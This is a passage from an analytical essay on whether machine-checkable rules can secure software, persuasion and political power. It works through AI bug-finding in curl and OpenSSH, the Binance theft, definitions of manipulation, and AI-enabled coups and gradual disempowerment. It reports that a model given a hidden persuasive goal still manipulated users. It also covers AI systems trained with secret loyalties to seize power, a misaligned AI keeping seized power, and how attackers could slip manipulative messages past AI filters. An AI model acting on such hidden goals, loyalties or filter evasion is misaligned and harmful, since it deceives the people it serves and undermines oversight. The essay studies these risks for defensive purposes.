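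The maintainers had also recently raised their threshold for calling something a vulnerability, so they might have accepted more of the same reports a year earlier. A checker can confirm that a defect exists, but the project has to decide how likely and how harmful a failure must be before it counts as a security problem.

The reports created a lot of work. Some suggested patches were almost right, but more often a person had to analyse a very long report and write the fix. Eleven of the reported bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote, and he was considering whether the project should stay in the programme.

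Curl may be an unusually hard test, because AI tools had already checked it many times. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (May 2026), Stenberg credited such tools with prompting 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months, including fixes for probably a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. In a trial across 48 projects, outside testers examined 97 findings that an early version of OSS Scanner had rated high or critical. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that only one was invalid and 11 were genuine but duplicated other findings.

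Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Help Net Security that a report with a working attack attached is "basically job done", because an engineer can verify it immediately. Running the attack checks the report's claim, so the maintainer can spend time on the repair instead of on deciding whether to believe the report.

Maintainers can also shorten the queue by removing exposed code before anyone finds the flaws in it. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how Anthropic used Claude to look for code that strangers could reach unnecessarily. In the remote-login program OpenSSH, people who had not logged in could reach 4,500 lines of code for an experimental feature that was off by default. After the developers' fix, people who had not logged in could no longer reach about 20% of the code. A change like this protects against every undiscovered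 flaw in the code it closes off and gives maintainers one report to read instead of dozens.

### Why late installers gain least

When maintainers release a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. This once took skilled people days or weeks. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. If the water utility waits for its yearly maintenance to install a patch, it may spend months exposed to an attack that someone built by studying the patch.

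The trend began before Mythos. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, cites data on 3,549 pairs of flaws and attacks, in which the median time from disclosure to a working attack fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. His employer, Alias Robotics, develops AI security agents, and the data cover only flaws for which somebody built an attack. They still suggest that organisations can no longer count on a long delay between disclosure and a working attack.

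Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call organisations with old software and few security staff "trailing-edge organizations". They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. This neglect may have been a reasonable gamble, because vulnerable businesses outnumbered the skilled criminals who could attack them.

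An attack pays if p × V is greater than c, where p is the chance of success, V is the payoff and c is the cost. Suppose a criminal has a one-in-ten chance of extorting $20,000 from the utility, for an expected return of $2,000. If the attack requires $5,000 of skilled labour, the criminal will choose another target. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the attack becomes profitable even though nothing at the utility has changed.

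AI also increases the number of patches that the utility must install. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Late installers therefore face more work and more attackers, and they benefit from each repair last, if at all. Faster repair elsewhere can even leave them worse off in the short run.

It is sometimes unclear who should install a repair. Stenberg describes a meeting with a very large American power infrastructure company, which had found an outdated copy of curl's library in a Windows system folder. Its staff asked the curl project to update the file, and he refused. The project publishes new versions of the library but doesn't run the company's computers.

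Premise 2 is therefore strongest for organisations that own their code and can install a repair within days. Even if AI wrote a perfect patch for a small water utility, the pumps would stay just as exposed until somebody found the time and money to install it.

### The Binance theft

Attackers can also steal an authorised user's identity instead of attacking the code. The controller's specification requires it to carry out commands from logged-in staff. If an intruder logs in with an engineer's stolen password and shuts down the pumps, the controller has still met its specification.

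On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) traces the preparations to June, when an engineer downloaded a tool the hackers had tampered with. A person familiar with the incident told the newspaper that an advertisement had put the malicious version above the real one in a search engine's results. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the hackers had already learned who worked on its digital wallets.

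In September a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, met someone online posing as the chief executive of a fictitious company and downloaded an "assignment" containing malicious code. On 20 October the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' machines. Nine days later they used one developer's computer and the other's credentials to start the theft. They moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes, and were still withdrawing funds nearly four hours after the first transfer. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

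Better software might have stopped the attack at some points. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* attributes part of the hackers' success to a flaw in the internal AI tool, which an AI repair system might have found. Engineers could also have written a stricter specification for the wallets, for example that any transfer above a certain size requires a one-hour wait and approval from someone on a different team. A machine could have checked that the software obeyed this rule. But the hackers might then have tried to deceive the approver too, and honest customers would have had to wait for their money.

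Binance's response included AI that looks for unusual user behaviour on its systems. In a similar use of AI, Mythos Preview helped a bank in Project Glasswing stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Nobody can write a complete specification of a suspicious transfer, because an instruction from the right account may still come from a thief. But the judgement involves no deep dispute about values, since nearly everyone agrees that impersonating a customer to take their money is theft.

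The strategy's division between AI and human institutions does not suit this work. Read strictly, it would exclude AI because no checker can confirm the result, but a court could not have ruled in the four minutes it took the XRP to leave Binance. An AI limited to tasks with exact specifications could repair the bank's software but could not try to stop the transfer of the $1.5 million.

### Who gets the strongest tools first

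A tool that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, so Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. In May it argued that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It first gave access to about 50 partners, and later to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Everyone else, including honest defenders, had to wait.

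Anthropic later partly worked around the problem by sharing the model's results but not the model itself. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service that scans a business customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer cannot ask the underlying model to write an attack, and a person must approve every patch. The company also set aside $35 million in credits for work on open-source security.

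Direct access remained scarcer. Anthropic said it was extending access with the US government, focusing on defenders of critical infrastructure who could meet strict security requirements. OSS Scanner is for established projects that can already keep up with their serious reports. Both rules are sensible ways to avoid leaks and wasted effort, but they favour organisations that are already well defended. The town's utility, with perhaps one overworked engineer, would struggle to qualify for either.

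Governments can also change the order. The Atlantic Council reported that in June 2026 the US administration applied export-control directives to Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, and that Anthropic disabled customers' access. By August, Anthropic was describing the model as broadly available.

An AI system could estimate how many flaws each applicant would repair, and a checker could later count the repairs. Neither could decide how to weigh a large American hospital group against fifty small water utilities, or against the utility targeted in Monterrey. The reasons behind premise 4 apply to these judgements about whose safety comes first as much as to a ruling on the mayor's election. For now, a company and one national government make most of these judgements, and the people of Monterrey cannot vote for either.

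## Why manipulation is hard to define without judging values

Premise 3 would be false for persuasion if there were a definition of manipulation that a machine could apply and that both the mayor and her rival accepted. Most definitions that philosophers and AI developers have proposed develop one of five ideas: a manipulator tells falsehoods, hides the influence, bypasses the target's reason, acts against the target's interests, or leads the target away from the conclusions they would reach through idealised deliberation.

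### Five definitions and four cases

Suppose four people in the town change their minds in the same year.

- A pensioner turns against the mayor after a chatbot tells her that water bills rose by 20% in the mayor's first term. This is true, but the bot leaves out that a state regulator ordered the increase. It also doesn't mention who is paying for it.
- A shopkeeper turns against the mayor after her rival gives a speech about a child who fell ill from the tap water. The story is true, and half the audience is in tears.
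- A smoker gives up cigarettes after seeing the health department's posters of diseased lungs. He already knew that smoking causes cancer.
- A lonely widower joins a church whose members have invited him to dinner every Sunday for a year.

Many people would call the bot manipulative and disagree about the others. The five definitions give these verdicts:

| Manipulation as | Selective argument | Moving speech | Health posters | Religious conversion |
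|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | No | No | No | Only if the church's teachings are false |
| Hidden influence | Yes, if the bot conceals its aim | Only if the staging works unnoticed | No | Only if the hosts hide their purpose |
| Bypassing reason | No, since she reasons from a fact | Depends on whether pity is a good reason | Depends on whether disgust is a good reason | Depends on whether friendship is a good reason |
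| Harm to the target's interests | Depends on whether the mayor deserves to lose | Depends on whether the mayor deserves to lose | No, if health matters most to him | Depends on what the faith is worth |
| Departure from idealised deliberation | Yes, if the missing fact would change her mind | Depends on whether his anger would survive reflection | No, if on reflection he would want to quit | Depends on what counts as enough reflection |

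### Falsehood and hidden influence

A rule against false statements would be the easiest to check, but it would miss the bot's messages to the pensioner, because every sentence in them is true. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, describes a news channel that constantly reports one group's crimes, which implies, without stating it, that the group commits an unusual number.

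One remedy is to count misleading impressions as well as false sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its 2026 revision, describes several such "trickery" accounts. In the philosopher Robert Noggle's 1996 version, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters most for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. This fits the bot, which draws the pensioner's attention to her bill and away from the regulator. But to apply it, a judge would have to decide how much water bills matter compared with everything else the mayor has done and how angry voters should be about a sick child, which is largely what the campaign is about.

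Some trickery accounts avoid this problem by making manipulation depend only on what the manipulator believes. If the rival privately thinks the child's illness had nothing to do with the mayor, she is giving voters a reason she considers bad. A court could look for evidence of that in the rival's emails without ruling on the mayor's record. But under this test, a sincere fanatic can never manipulate anyone. The test also works badly for chatbots. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that people generally think AI systems have no intentions, and that an AI may manipulate without anyone intending it. Tarsney gives the example of a campaign whose AI sends voters misleading texts that nobody on the staff knows about.

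Definitions based on hidden influence also partly fit the bot. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes manipulation as covertly pursuing an aim that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect. The pensioner might have taken the bot less seriously if she had known that the rival's campaign was paying for it.

Yet people often manipulate each other openly. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and neither do friends who pressure someone to smoke. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) therefore describes manipulation as only "often" covert, and *The Hidden Puppet Master* treats hiddenness as one of several features, not all of which have to be present. This is a sensible way to study manipulation, but it gives a checker no rule for passing or failing a message.

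Hidden influence is also common where nobody minds it. The shopkeeper knows that the rival wants his vote, but he may not notice that her speechwriter put the child's story just before the appeal for donations. A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit at eye level influences customers without their noticing, and some influence is unavoidable because some food has to go there. A town that banned hidden influence would have to decide which aims and techniques people must reveal. That decision requires the same ethical judgement that Renée DiResta made about political advertising disguised as local news.

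### Bypassing reason

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem with such definitions. If "bypassing" reason means avoiding thought altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, hardly anything qualifies. If it means any influence other than rational argument, the definition includes the lung posters, which told the smoker nothing new, and even a candidate dressing well for a job interview. Philosophers can reply that emotions are sometimes rational, and that disgust is a fitting response to lung disease. But they then need to explain which emotional appeals are fitting, which is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

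Some manipulation works only if the target can reason. For example, a candidate with no religious beliefs might quote scripture because he expects devout voters to infer that he shares their values.

Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure manipulation by having a language model look for eight manipulative cues in conversations about public policy, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. On clear examples labelled by outside experts, the model was right 94.8% of the time. They then built a harder set from replies that an earlier version of the model had flagged, using up to 100 for each cue, and asked two people to label each reply. The updated model matched these human labels only 57.3% of the time.

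A better model might not close this gap, because people disagreed too. When experts labelled a small number of the hard examples, their agreement was 0.15 with the model and −0.046 with laypeople, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The sample was too small to show how much people disagree, but engineers cannot score a detector against labels that people dispute. Appeals to fear, for example, are hard to label because some are justified. A detector that flagged them all would flag health department warnings, and to exempt the justified ones it would have to distinguish justified fears from unjustified ones.

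### The target's interests

Perhaps manipulation depends on whom the influence serves. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which is about robots that adapt to their users, defines manipulation as steering people in ways that mainly serve the system or its designers. It concludes that evaluators cannot identify manipulation by detecting influence alone and must also compare the influence with the user's own goals. Similarly, the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, as Akbulut and colleagues explain.

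This works well for fraud, where hardly anyone disputes the harm, but much less well in an election. To decide whether the bot harmed the pensioner by turning her against the mayor, a court would have to decide who ought to be mayor. The widower's case is no easier, because his new friends believe they helped save his soul, while his daughter may believe they want his house.

The definition also leaves out manipulation for a person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend has helped her, but it would still have been better to help her without manipulation. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), however, suggests that playing on a person's fears perhaps shouldn't count as manipulation if that person is planning something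 dangerous.

Some philosophers think the search for a definition is hopeless. Felicia Ackerman argues that manipulation has many typical features, such as deception, pressure and playing on impulses, but that none is necessary or sufficient. Shlomo Cohen describes a continuum from clear manipulation to clearly innocent influence, with no sharp boundary. Legislatures could still act without a precise definition. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that anyone can define the everyday concept precisely, but he proposes a legal right against manipulation, using an approximate definition that he thinks is good enough for regulation.

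Courts can work with an approximate definition because a judge can hear both sides of a doubtful case and explain the decision. A machine can apply the same definition, but somebody has to settle what it means in doubtful cases before anyone can check the machine's answers. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes a rule that an AI model should influence people "only through legitimate means". It lists evidence and good arguments as examples of such means, and emotional manipulation as a violation. The rule may well improve the model's behaviour, but the rival could accept all of it and still defend her speech.

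### Idealised deliberation as an experiment

Tarsney tries to avoid these disputes with a new definition designed for AI. He calls a statement manipulative if it tends to move a person's choice away from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions". Under these conditions, she has seen all the relevant publicly available information and has had enough time to think, given the difficulty of the choice. Tarsney does not assume that she reasons well. He defines deception the same way, but for beliefs instead of choices.

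Suppose the pensioner thinks there is a 30% chance that the mayor was to blame for the higher bills. After reading the regulator's order and everything else on the subject, she would put the chance at 40%. If the bot moves her to 80%, she is 40 points from her considered answer instead of 10, and the bot has deceived her. If the same selective argument moves her only to 45%, she is 5 points away, and the argument is acceptable. The result doesn't depend on whether the message is literally true or on the intention behind it.

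This definition comes closest to refuting premise 3, because it replaces a judgement about values with an experiment. Researchers could ask people for their views before and after they talked to a chatbot, then give them the full record and time to study it. The mayor and her rival could agree in advance to accept the findings. This might well work for a narrow factual question, such as who raised the water bills.

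One obstacle is the amount of human work required. Tarsney estimates that evaluating a single model would take at least thousands of hours, and campaigns are likely to use many customised versions. He therefore suggests training "defensive systems", AI models that add missing context to what other AIs write. A defensive system could attach the regulator's order to the bot's message. But its designers would have to teach it which omissions matter, and a badly chosen counterargument can mislead people as easily as the original message. Tarsney would make such a system compulsory only with very strong assurances of political neutrality, for example if its training relied on feedback from a random sample of the population.

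The other obstacle is that somebody must decide which information is relevant and how much time is enough, and this would remain even if the experiment were free. If the shopkeeper spends a week reading water-quality reports, his anger may fade. The mayor would call that clear thinking, while her rival would say he had forgotten what the figures mean for a child. In the widower's case, the relevant information could fill a library, and many believers hold that nobody can understand a faith without living it. A year of Sunday dinners might be how the church manipulated him, or part of the deliberation he needed.

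### Christiano and Dai on recognising a manipulative message

An AI might be able to predict the result of idealised deliberation without anyone carrying it out. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI, debated this possibility online in 2021. Christiano had written a story about a future in which AI could protect most people from AI-powered persuasion. Dai asked how people could avoid hostile messages without shutting themselves off from everyone they didn't already trust.

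Christiano replied that automated systems would read most messages before he did and warn him about their intended effects. If an attacker's AI can predict that a message will probably make him act for reasons he wouldn't endorse, an equally capable defending AI can predict it too. Senders might also have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability, so that a manipulator would lose something even if the defence detected the manipulation only afterwards.

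Dai then described a harder attack. Someone tells an AI assistant to talk to Christiano in their name, perhaps for years, to maximize the chance that he adopts a certain religion or moral theory and spreads it to his friends. The assistant also tries to avoid looking hostile. Dai asked how a filter could tell this from an ordinary conversation about right and wrong.

Dai guessed that a filter might learn what each person would naturally say and flag anything unusual. But people sometimes change their minds in unusual directions. Someone who had honestly done so might keep quiet if their own AI warned them that Christiano's AI would flag it if they told him. In that case, Dai argued, moral progress would depend more on what the filters predicted and let through than on what people thought. A mistake in the filters could also become permanent, because people working together to correct it could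 not tell honest collaborators from attackers.

Christiano answered that he would have the AI examine a message's effects instead of guessing whether its sender was malicious. He thought that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. This is clearest when an attacker writes many messages and picks the one most likely to mislead, since an equally skilled defender would predict the same effect. He conceded that the argument becomes "fuzzier" if the defender cannot tell manipulation from deliberation, and that idealised deliberation is probably something people do together.

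Dai asked how the AI would compute how far a message leads someone away from idealised deliberation. The attack might rest on a philosophical mistake that neither the person nor the AI could detect. Christiano responded with a simple model, which uses three quantities:

- X is the judgement the person would reach after idealised deliberation.
- X′ is the judgement she actually reaches.
- X″ is the AI's best estimate of X after it has observed X′.

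Suppose the pensioner's AI estimates that after full reflection she would rate the mayor 6 out of 10. An attacker sends her a message that both the attacker and the AI can predict will lower her stated rating by two points, whether or not the mayor deserves it. She reads it and says 4. The AI adds the two points back, so X″ is still 6.

In general, people should not be able to predict which way their own best estimate will move. If the AI knew that the message would lower its estimate to 5, it should have lowered the estimate already. So as long as the AI knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker cannot predictably push X″ either way. The AI also learns less from X′ after a manipulative message. If the message were strong enough to make everyone say 4, the AI would learn nothing from her answer about what she would think on reflection.

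The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that the AI can estimate X, which is what Dai had asked about. Christiano listed several complications, and first conceded that nobody has a definition of the real idealised process. He added that a well-designed AI would not defer to people merely by treating their judgements as evidence, and that an attacker might know things about other people that the defender didn't.

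The model also protects the AI's decisions more than the pensioner's. On election day she will vote according to X′, and the town will count that vote. An AI that acted on X″ instead would be overruling her based on a prediction she couldn't check. It could warn her about the message, but that would also be an attempt to influence her vote.

### Picking the best of ten messages

Christiano tried to make Dai's attack more precise. He imagined an attacker who samples a few things a person might plausibly say and sends the one that best supports the desired conclusion. Each message looks natural, but the effect of these choices builds over time.

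Suppose the attacker's AI writes ten natural messages about the mayor and sends the pensioner the most persuasive one. If the persuasiveness of natural messages follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best of ten will be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on average. One such message proves very little, since about one natural message in sixteen is at least that persuasive.

The pattern is easier to see after four messages. If nobody had selected them, their average would usually be close to zero, with a standard error of 1/√4, or 0.5. An average of 1.54 is about three standard errors above zero, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. Christiano expected a defender to notice such a pattern after a few messages and treat the next one with more suspicion.

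Suppose a retired engineer from the water plant has copies of safety warnings that the mayor ignored. She writes to the pensioner four times without choosing among drafts. Because her evidence is good, her messages are also 1.54 standard deviations more persuasive than the average critic's. The defender's calculation gives the same result for her as for the attacker.

Christiano acknowledged this problem. A defender can tell which of two messages is more persuasive, but it never sees the messages that the attacker discarded, so it cannot tell whether a conclusion keeps winning because the arguments for it are good or because someone is selecting them. He thought this problem could arise only when the right answer depends on something that other people know but the reader and her AI do not. That is common in local politics, and the engineer's documents are an example.

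A defender might look at the spread of the messages as well as their average. The best of ten varies less from one occasion to the next, with a standard deviation of about 0.59 instead of 1. But four messages are too few to measure the spread reliably, and an attacker who knew about the test could sometimes send a weaker message.

Even proof that someone chose a message for its persuasive effect would not establish manipulation, because honest speakers do this too. The rival's speechwriter may draft ten openings and keep the one that moves a test audience most. To distinguish the attacker from the engineer, the defender would need to know how persuasive an honest case against the mayor ought to be. This depends partly on the facts and partly on how seriously people should take an ignored warning.

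Christiano had a different answer for the hardest moral questions, which was to postpone them. Until rapid technological change was over, people would put off much of their moral deliberation and tell their AIs not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. He worried that people might keep arguing online anyway and tell their AIs not to protect them. He also worried, though less, that communities might not regain their trust in one another afterwards. Whatever the long-run merits of separating deliberation from competition, the town has to hold its election while AI is still improving.

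### Tests that need less judgement

Engineers can still check some things that often accompany manipulation. One is *provenance*, a record of where a piece of content came from. Tarsney proposes that AI-generated content carry a mark, such as a QR code, that links to the exact model, the prompt and the full unedited output. The pensioner could then see that someone had told the bot to blame the mayor for her bills.

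Such a record is hard to attach to a short text message, so Tarsney prefers that AI companies keep records of what their models write. This could work while a few companies control the most capable models, but would be much harder to enforce against people who run their own. An innocent-looking prompt can also produce manipulative replies. Akbulut and colleagues gave a model a hidden persuasive goal but told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Their automated judge still found manipulative cues in 8.8% of its replies, and the model changed people's views on policy about as often as when told to manipulate.

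A simpler rule would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, as California's SB 1001 does. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework for organisations, treats regular reminders that a user is talking to an AI as a technical requirement, but leaves each organisation to write its own criteria for distinguishing legitimate influence from unacceptable manipulation. This is much the same division as between premises 1 and 3. A machine can confirm that the reminder appeared, but the reminder doesn't supply the fact the bot omitted. Tarsney notes that people can be manipulated even when they know someone is trying to manipulate them, as with advertising. A disclosure rule also wouldn't apply to a human volunteer who read the bot's script aloud on the doorstep.

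Software can also look for coordinated accounts, although it cannot distinguish a fraud from a well-organised movement. Another limit is that false stories spread beyond the accounts that start them. *Designing AI-Enabled Countermeasures to Cognitive Warfare* (Van Diggelen, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Sydney, where a man killed six people at a shopping centre in April 2024. Accounts with a history of antisemitic or pro-Kremlin posts helped to spread the name of a Jewish university student who had nothing to do with the attack. At least one of them appears to have belonged to a wider influence operation. Other users and the television outlet 7 News repeated the name, and the student faced about 14 hours of online abuse.

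A detector might have caught some of the early accounts, but it would have had no basis for flagging a television channel. Blocking the student's name would have been too crude, because many of the 72,000 posts that mentioned him were attempts to correct the lie. Van Diggelen and colleagues also warn that people feel censored when a platform removes their posts. Some people who shared the name probably believed the lie and might have taken a removal as evidence of a cover-up.

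Fact-checking would have helped in Sydney, since the student either was or wasn't the attacker. It would do less for the pensioner, because the bot's figure of 20% is correct. A fact-checker could add that a regulator ordered the increase. The rival might then want a note that the mayor had never objected to it, and the mayor might want one about the old pipes the money replaced. Even if every note were true, someone would still have to decide when to stop adding them.

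Defensive AI could do much of this checking under premise 1, once the town had chosen its rules. Together the tests would stop many impostors and false stories. They would not stop a chatbot that says it is an AI, names the campaign that pays for it, uses a single account, and tells the pensioner only carefully chosen truths every evening until the election. The mayor could call that manipulation, and her rival could reply that party volunteers have always done the same.

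## Why illegitimate power is hard to define without judging values

To refute premise 3 for power, someone would need an exact rule that stops people from taking or keeping control wrongly and leaves honest winners alone. The town's residents could lose control in at least three ways:

- The mayor loses the election, orders the AI systems that run the police drones and the town hall's doors to keep her rival out, and announces that she has won.
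- The mayor wins every election and uses her lawful powers to fill the court and the election office with allies, until nobody who could stop her wants to.
- Nobody plots anything. AI systems gradually take over the town's jobs, its newspaper and most of the council's work, and after ten years the residents still vote but their votes change very little.

A definition covering all three would also have to exclude a landslide winner, a mayor who replaces incompetent officials, and a town glad to be rid of its paperwork.

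### Sudden seizures

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, wrote a report on AI-enabled coups with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. In the podcast interview AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), he begins with coups that don't involve AI, drawing on Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that a military coup succeeds when soldiers expect it to. Few soldiers want to fight their colleagues, so each tries to end up on the winning side. The plotters seize a radio station, announce that the generals support them, and occupy a few important buildings. If nobody contradicts them, the announcement becomes true. A tenth of an army can win this way even if most of the others prefer the old government, because the others cannot safely find out what their colleagues think.

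After seizing power, the plotters still need the country to function. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana after which the soldiers returned power to a more democratic government because so much of society was unhappy with their rule. He argues that AI could remove this constraint by replacing the officials, workers and eventually soldiers who might refuse to cooperate. He also worries that a developer could give AI systems *secret loyalties* by training them to serve one person without anyone else knowing. If a tenth of a military's AI systems had such a loyalty, they would be enough to seize power during a constitutional crisis in which the rest did nothing.

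Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he called "very made up". He thinks company leaders will probably want somewhat more power, but that they may be unwilling to go as far as secret loyalties, that society may add checks first, and that the plot may fail for technical reasons. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, the report's page on the forum LessWrong, argues that someone who relies on AI to seize power cannot easily use people to control the AI, so a misaligned AI could keep the power for itself. This matters a great deal to the plotter, but the town would need a defence whether the plotter or the AI ended up with the power.

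Premise 3 is weakest for this kind of threat. Davidson describes a military coup as an abrupt and illegal transfer of power, and nearly everyone would agree that the mayor has done something similar if she loses and locks the winner out. But "illegal" makes the definition depend on whose law counts. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that the United States exists because part of the United Kingdom broke away illegally. Davidson conceded that AI systems built to enforce today's law might lock in too much. Anyone who approves of the American Revolution but condemns the mayor has to appeal to something besides legality.

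### Power gained by lawful steps

Davidson also worries about *executive coups*, in which a leader who already holds office removes the checks on it one at a time. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, and by 2020 many observers considered it authoritarian. People who agree that a democracy has ended may still disagree about when it ended. Mature democracies have resisted military coups well but executive coups less well, so executive coups may be the more realistic danger for them.

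Exclusive access to the best AI systems would give such a leader's side an advantage in the long political struggle against courts and legislatures. AI would also let her rely on fewer human supporters, so she would need fewer justifications that they could accept. Davidson thinks that under current American law it might be completely legal to program military robots to follow only the head of state's instructions.

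Suppose the town tries to stop its mayor with an exact rule that no mayor may appoint more than half of the judges. A machine could enforce this rule, but the mayor could still appoint half and persuade the council to cut the other judges' budgets. A longer list of forbidden steps would catch more of her moves, but it would also obstruct an honest successor who has to replace the corrupt judges she leaves behind. To tell the two mayors apart, someone would have to judge what the appointments are for and whether the new judges would ever rule against the mayor who chose them.

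### Slow loss of influence

The most discussed account of the third threat is the "gradual disempowerment" scenario of Kulveit and colleagues (2025). It requires neither a plot nor a sudden jump in what AI can do. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises how this need might disappear. In the economy, AI replaces workers and then the people who make economic decisions. In culture, AI-generated material changes how ideas spread and may exploit human weaknesses. In politics, AI runs an efficient state that no longer needs citizens to take part. These changes can reinforce each other. For example, a council that gets most of its revenue from an automated data centre has less reason to listen to residents who object to the centre's water use.

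In a LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter accepted much of the mechanism but expected power to pass to a few people rather than be lost to humans altogether. If AI-run companies still have shareholders, the shareholders can collect the profits and spend them as they like. Politicians could also win votes by opposing a system that was starving the voters. Another commenter doubted that the scenario is plausible if each AI reliably does what its user wants, since people who saw disaster coming could ask their AI how to prevent it. A third replied that people want incompatible things. An assistant could faithfully give someone a comfortable life without difficult questions while that person gradually lost influence over the future.

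Jedlička objects that the scenario includes feedback that speeds up the loss but none that slows it down. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight back, so that history takes different paths or reverses. This makes a smooth decline less likely. But resistance depends partly on the leverage people would be losing, since a strike would not achieve much if nobody needed the workers.

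Even if the critics are wrong about the forecast, a machine would need a definition of loss of control. Residents who let an AI schedule pump maintenance have given up some control, and few would want it back. If the AI also writes the budget and the councillors approve it unread, some residents will call this good administration and others will say that they no longer govern themselves. Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that a cruel dictator's loss of control over society differs from the loss of democratic control. Counting the decisions made by humans would treat the two as equally bad. A better rule would have to identify whose influence matters and which transfers of influence people would regret after idealised deliberation. That brings back the difficulties with manipulation.

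### Measuring power in bits and in goals

Researchers have proposed ways to measure power directly, without first deciding who deserves it. One measure, *empowerment*, is about how much an agent can affect what it later observes. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, defines it as a *channel capacity*, a term from communication theory for the most information that a channel can carry. Here the channel runs from the agent's actions, A, to its later observations, S:

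Empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S) over all choices of p(A)

Here, p(A) gives the probability of each action. I(A; S) is the *mutual information*, the average number of bits someone would learn about the action from the observation. If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is log2 of the number of outcomes the agent can distinguish. An agent whose actions make no difference to the observation has zero bits of empowerment.

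A second measure starts from goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of them. They represent a goal by a reward function R, which assigns a number to each state of the world. The optimal value V*(s) is the most total reward an agent can expect if it starts in state s and counts each later step's reward at a fraction γ of the one before. Averaging V*(s) over many possible goals gives the *average optimal value*. Turner and colleagues then subtract the reward for the starting state, which the agent cannot control, and rescale the result:

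POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average over goals of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Imagine two towns that are identical except that one mayor won her election, while the other lost and used an AI surveillance system to stay in office. Each mayor makes one decision about the water utility: raise bills, cut them, replace the pipes or sell the utility. Each option is certain to lead to a different, permanent outcome.

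Each mayor can reach four distinguishable outcomes, so she has log2 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. To calculate POWER, suppose that each possible goal gives every outcome a value drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A mayor picks the best outcome for her goal, and the best of n such values averages n/(n + 1), or 0.8 for four. The outcome lasts forever, so V*(s) − R(s) is γ/(1 − γ) times the outcome's value. The scaling factor in POWER cancels this fraction, so POWER is 0.8. The same calculation works for mayors with fewer options.

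| Mayor | Options | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election winner | 4 | 2 bits | 0.80 |
| Usurper | 4 | 2 bits | 0.80 |
| Election winner whose court blocks two options | 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| Usurper whose staff refuse to carry out two options | 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 |

How each mayor came to office doesn't affect the result of either formula. Engineers could add the town's history to the description of each state, but both formulas would still depend only on what the mayor can do next. They could subtract something for a stolen election, but somebody would first have to judge whether the election was stolen.

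The measures detect some checks on power, since the winner's score falls when the court can block her. But the usurper's score falls by the same amount when her staff refuse to obey, and a rightful mayor's score would too if saboteurs stopped her from governing.

Measuring the residents' power may be more useful than measuring the mayor's. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) want to track how much power people retain as they come to depend on AI. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, they prove that empowerment can be high when people control only things they don't care about. If the town let each resident choose among 1,024 colours for the water bill, the choice would give each of them 10 bits of empowerment. A yes-or-no vote on selling the utility would give at most one bit, even to a resident whose vote always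 decided the result.

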